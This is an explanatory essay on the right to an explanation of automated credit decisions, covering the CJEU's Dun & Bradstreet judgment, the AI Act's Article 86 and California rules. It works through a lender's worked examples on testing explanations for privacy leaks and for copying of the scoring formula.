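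Suppose the lender recorded two years in the job instead of four, and its letter shows the applicant that figure. The applicant can spot the mistake, but this helps only if someone at the lender has the authority to correct the record and reverse the refusal. If the letter goes to an old address, a stranger learns the applicant's income and debt. If most of the lender's recording mistakes affect people who used to work abroad, accurate letters will not make its decisions fair.

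### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what this requires in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025.

According to the CJEU's judgment in *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The country's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment's logic to CK. The company appealed, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

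Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed very little to CK. Extracts on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, show that it had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards it. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

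The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The main purpose is to let people state their view and challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. The extracts on datenrecht.ch add that a detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason, but that a company must still explain a complicated process.

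The lender would therefore not meet its duty by sending the applicant its scoring formula or a letter that said only "your score was too low."

A company that believes an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data cannot refuse to provide it on that ground alone. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had ruled out access, in principle, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

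The weights a lender gives to factors such as debt might be a trade secret, while comparing the applicant with a real customer would involve a third party's data. An authority could reasonably treat these differently, because the applicant may need to know how heavily debt counted but hardly ever needs another customer's record. The lender could avoid using a real record by inventing an example.

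Disclosure can also be limited to a few people. In lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, EU rules cited by the CJEU let a court show a document only to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and that side's lawyer. Those rules do not directly cover a request like CK's, but a similar arrangement would let an applicant's expert test the formula without making it public.

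### The court's suggestion of a counterfactual

The CJEU also suggested that one suitable way for a company to explain a credit assessment might be to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The court did not require this kind of explanation, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

Counterfactuals are easy to check, because an authority can enter the changed record into the model and see whether the decision changes. Feature scores have no equally simple check. But a counterfactual does not show whether debt deserves the weight it gets, or whether the lender recorded the applicant's debt correctly, so the applicant also needs to see the recorded data.

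An authority that examines a single request may see little danger in disclosing one point near the decision boundary. But the lender may send thousands of letters, and people can combine them to copy the model. The balancing procedure considers each request separately, so it is poorly suited to a risk that comes from their combination.

### When a person makes the final decision

If a loan officer reads the model's output and then decides, the decision might not count as solely automated. The CJEU narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which, as Metikoš explains, extended the right to an explanation to certain preparatory decisions. A credit agency's score can therefore be covered by this right even when another company refuses the loan.

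Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects the person. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations, the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the one that built it, and applies even when a human makes the decision.

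The start date of this right is harder to establish. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 86 unchanged, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these uses as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. A lender could therefore argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to explain.

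It is also unclear whether Article 86 covers older systems. If a high-risk system entered service before the postponed date, the amended Article 111 generally applies the Act to organisations using it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a court applied this limit to Article 86, a private lender that kept its present formula might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act, though its duties under the GDPR would not change.

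California takes a different approach to human involvement. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Updates to the CCPA Regulations* (2026) describes rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, including loans. Businesses must notify people before using it, let them opt out (with exceptions) and give them access to information about its use. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

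The rules do not apply if a human reviewer is really making the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This gives lenders a reason to provide their loan officers with good explanations, but also to exaggerate how much the officers do. In the EU, once Article 86 applies, it would cover the decision whether or not a human reviewer really makes it.

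Many loans may also fall outside California's rules because the state's privacy act exempts personal information subject to the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, a federal law on financial institutions' customer data. Mayer Brown mentions this exception in its advice on cybersecurity audits.

Where the rules apply, the business must also assess whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits. It must review the assessment at least every three years, and within 45 days of a material change in how it processes the data. Starting to send counterfactuals might count as such a change.

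### The EDPS's advice on explanation tools

The EDPS wrote its November 2025 guidance for EU institutions, so it does not bind a private lender, but the lender could use the same method. The EDPS treats a system that nobody can interpret or explain as a risk in itself. It suggests documenting the system, considering tools such as LIME or SHAP, and analysing the system's outputs statistically.

The documentation should cover the type of model and why it was chosen, where the training data came from and why they are suitable, how accurate the system is for different groups, its possible biases, and its limits. Most of this concerns the system as a whole, so the lender can prepare it without explaining individual decisions.

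This part of the guidance recommends LIME and SHAP without discussing what their scores might disclose. It covers the leaking of training data through a system's outputs later, as a separate security risk. An organisation that worked through the risks one at a time could therefore add SHAP reports to reduce one risk without noticing that it had increased the risk of leaking training data.

### How much power an explanation gives

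Metikoš accepts that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment nominally lets people contest a decision, but doubts that it gives them the means to hold a company to account. The company chooses what to explain, and it may also gain time by claiming a trade secret, because the authorities that must then weigh the interests are already overworked. In CK's case, which concerned a contract worth €10 a month, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's answer.

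Part of the criticism depends on how one reads the judgment. Metikoš reads it as excluding the mathematical formula from what people can receive. The CJEU's summary can also be read more narrowly, to mean that a formula alone is not enough. Under that reading, an applicant could ask for both the formula and a plain explanation, and an authority or court would decide on any claim of secrecy.

Another reply is that explanations have value even when they don't change the outcome. Metikoš cites procedural justice research that found people can value transparency and a chance to take part, whether or not these affect the result. But for the same reason, he fears that a considerate letter could leave an unfair decision in place.

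Metikoš wants to keep the right. He hopes the CJEU, which has not yet interpreted Article 86, will read it as requiring interpretable models in high-stakes cases and as much access as possible for critical outsiders. He concedes that this would be a radical change from the court's current approach.

Applicants can find some faults from their own explanations, but not others. An applicant whose letter says "two years in the job" can dispute it with a contract that shows four. But suppose that, among applicants who would have repaid, the lender refuses 45% of women and 30% of men. Every letter could be accurate, and no applicant could discover the difference from their own. Somebody would have to compare many decisions, and the lender could not safely give every applicant the access needed to do that.

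### An assessment for the lender

Suppose the lender uses its four-parameter formula, trained on thousands of ordinary loans, and has so far told applicants only "approved" or "refused". It could begin its assessment with a table like this:

| Recipient | Purpose | Main asset at risk | Route of disclosure | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Check the data, contest the decision or plan a new application | The applicant's own record; the formula | A stolen or shared letter; many letters combined | Try to rebuild the formula from letters | Secure delivery; few stored copies |
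| Loan officer | Decide whether to overrule the model | Every applicant's record | Staff access | Plant errors in test files; check which files each officer can open | Access to assigned cases only, with a log |
| Auditor | Find discrimination, errors and leaks | Training records; the formula | Inside access | Attack the model; check a sample of letters | Work on the lender's computers, with no copies taken away |
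| Public | Judge how the lender makes decisions | Customers' records; the formula | Publication | Compare successive publications | Noise; no real records |

The next step is to decide which risks matter most. The EDPS reproduces a grid that combines the likelihood of a risk with the severity of its effects on people. The lender might consider it fairly unlikely that someone will steal a letter, but the harm would be significant, so the risk is high. The formula is even less likely to expose a past borrower, which makes that a medium risk. Someone may well copy the formula, but this by itself would do people very little harm, so the risk is low even though the lender might lose money.

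### Testing the applicant's letter

A lender's letter to a rejected applicant should list the income, debt and time in the job that the lender recorded, state how each affected the decision, and describe changes that would have led to approval. Since the letter already states these figures, a thief would learn nothing new about the applicant if it also included Shapley values. The lender should therefore protect the applicant by controlling the delivery and storage of its letters and any scores it keeps separately.

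To protect the formula, the lender might decide to give each applicant only one counterfactual, and always for debt. It could test this by imagining three refused applicants who compare their letters (amounts in thousands of euros):

| Income | Years in job | Highest debt the lender would have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 9 |
| 36 | 2 | 12 |
| 30 | 3 | 11 |

The first two letters show that 6,000 euros more income raises the limit by 3,000 euros. The first and third show that another year in the job raises it by 2,000. The applicants can therefore work out that

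highest debt = 0.5·income + 2·years in job − 10

This is the lender's exact decision boundary. Rounding each limit down to a multiple of 2,000 euros would change the three figures to 8, 12 and 10. For someone with an income of 40,000 euros and five years in the job, the copied rule would then give a limit of about 20,700 euros instead of 20,000. That is still close, so rounding would do little to protect the formula.

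Giving only one counterfactual thus deprives applicants of useful advice, and three applicants could still work out the formula by comparing letters. This lender might as well describe all three possible changes. If it used a network with hundreds of features instead, limiting the number of counterfactuals would slow copying, because each one would reveal only one point on a complicated boundary. The lender would then also have to test whether the explanations made membership inference easier.

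### Testing explanations for staff and auditors

The loan officer needs the recorded data, the supporting documents, the score, the threshold, the feature scores and a note of the model's known weaknesses. To test whether this information helps, the lender could give officers 200 test files, 40 of which contain a planted error that leads to the wrong recommendation. Suppose that without explanations, the officers correct 12 of the 40 errors and wrongly overturn 3 of the 160 sound recommendations, and that with explanations, they correct 22 and wrongly overturn 9.

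This looks like a clear improvement, but errors may be much rarer in real files. If only 20 files in 1,000 contained an error, the same rates would mean about 5 more corrections and 37 more sound recommendations overturned. The lender might then tell officers to check the documents before overruling the model. It should also examine wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately, because they harm different people.

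The auditor needs the most access: the formula, the training records and a large sample of decisions. The auditor can test whether the changes promised in the letters lead to approval by entering them into the model. If all 500 letters in a random sample pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all the letters are wrong. To check privacy, the auditor could retrain the formula without the most unusual borrowers and measure how much the parameters change. For a larger model, the auditor would need to run membership inference attacks and report results for the most exposed borrowers as well as averages.

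Checking for discrimination may require data that the lender does not hold, such as applicants' ethnicity. The July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council allows organisations that provide or use AI systems to process such sensitive data exceptionally, and only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An auditor may therefore need to put more personal data at risk to find unfairness. The lender could let the auditor hold the sensitive data separately, use them only for that test, and delete them afterwards.

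When the lender claims that part of an explanation is secret, a data protection authority or court also has to see that part. The lender should therefore keep a complete version of each type of explanation ready, marking what it considers secret and giving the reasons.

### Testing what the public receives

Without showing anyone's record, the lender can tell the public which data it uses, whether each feature raises or lowers the score, and how often the model is wrong for different groups. It can also publish a few explanations of decisions about invented applicants.

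Even averages need testing, because people can compare one publication with the next. Suppose the lender reports an average debt of 8,000 euros for 1,000 customers, and a week later 8,030 euros for the same customers and one new one. Anyone can calculate the newcomer's debt:

1,001 × 8,030 − 1,000 × 8,000 = 38,030 euros

The lender could add random noise of about 50 euros to each average, as in the earlier example of differential privacy. Estimating the newcomer's debt multiplies that noise by about 1,000, so the estimate would be wrong by tens of thousands of euros, though the average would hardly change. Publishing once a year would also help, because each new report would include many new customers. The lender should apply the same test to averages in applicants' letters, since applicants who compare their letters can see how those averages change over time.

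The four recipients might then receive the following:

| Information | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's recorded data | Yes | Yes, for assigned cases | A sample | No |
| Changes that would have led to approval | Yes | Yes | A sample, to check | Invented examples |
| Feature scores | On request | Yes | Yes | Invented examples |
| The formula | On request, unless an authority or court upholds a claim of secrecy | If it helps to check a case | Yes | Depends on a value judgement |
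| Training records | No | No | On the lender's computers | No |
| Error rates by group | A short summary | Yes | Yes, with the underlying data | Yes, with protection for small groups |

### Choices that tests cannot settle

Publishing the four-parameter formula would put past borrowers at very little risk. Outsiders could look for unfair weights, and applicants could check their own results. But competitors could copy the formula, some applicants might adjust their finances just to pass, and a thief who obtained someone's feature scores could more easily work out that person's income. Tests can show how likely some of these effects are, but how much public scrutiny is worth depends on what one thinks a lender owes to the people it judges.

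The lender also has to make value judgements when it rates risks, such as whether exposure as a past borrower is a "limited" or a "significant" harm. The EDPS leaves each organisation to decide how likely and how serious a risk is, and which risks to accept. This is practical because organisations differ, but it lets the lender set the limit for risks that mostly fall on other people.

The hardest choices are those in which people's interests conflict. Suppose a more detailed letter from a lender would help 300 more applicants a year find mistakes in their records, but would let a determined attacker identify two past borrowers. Applicants can ask for the extra detail and complain if they don't get it. The two borrowers probably don't know the letters exist, so nobody will argue their side unless the lender asks someone to represent them.
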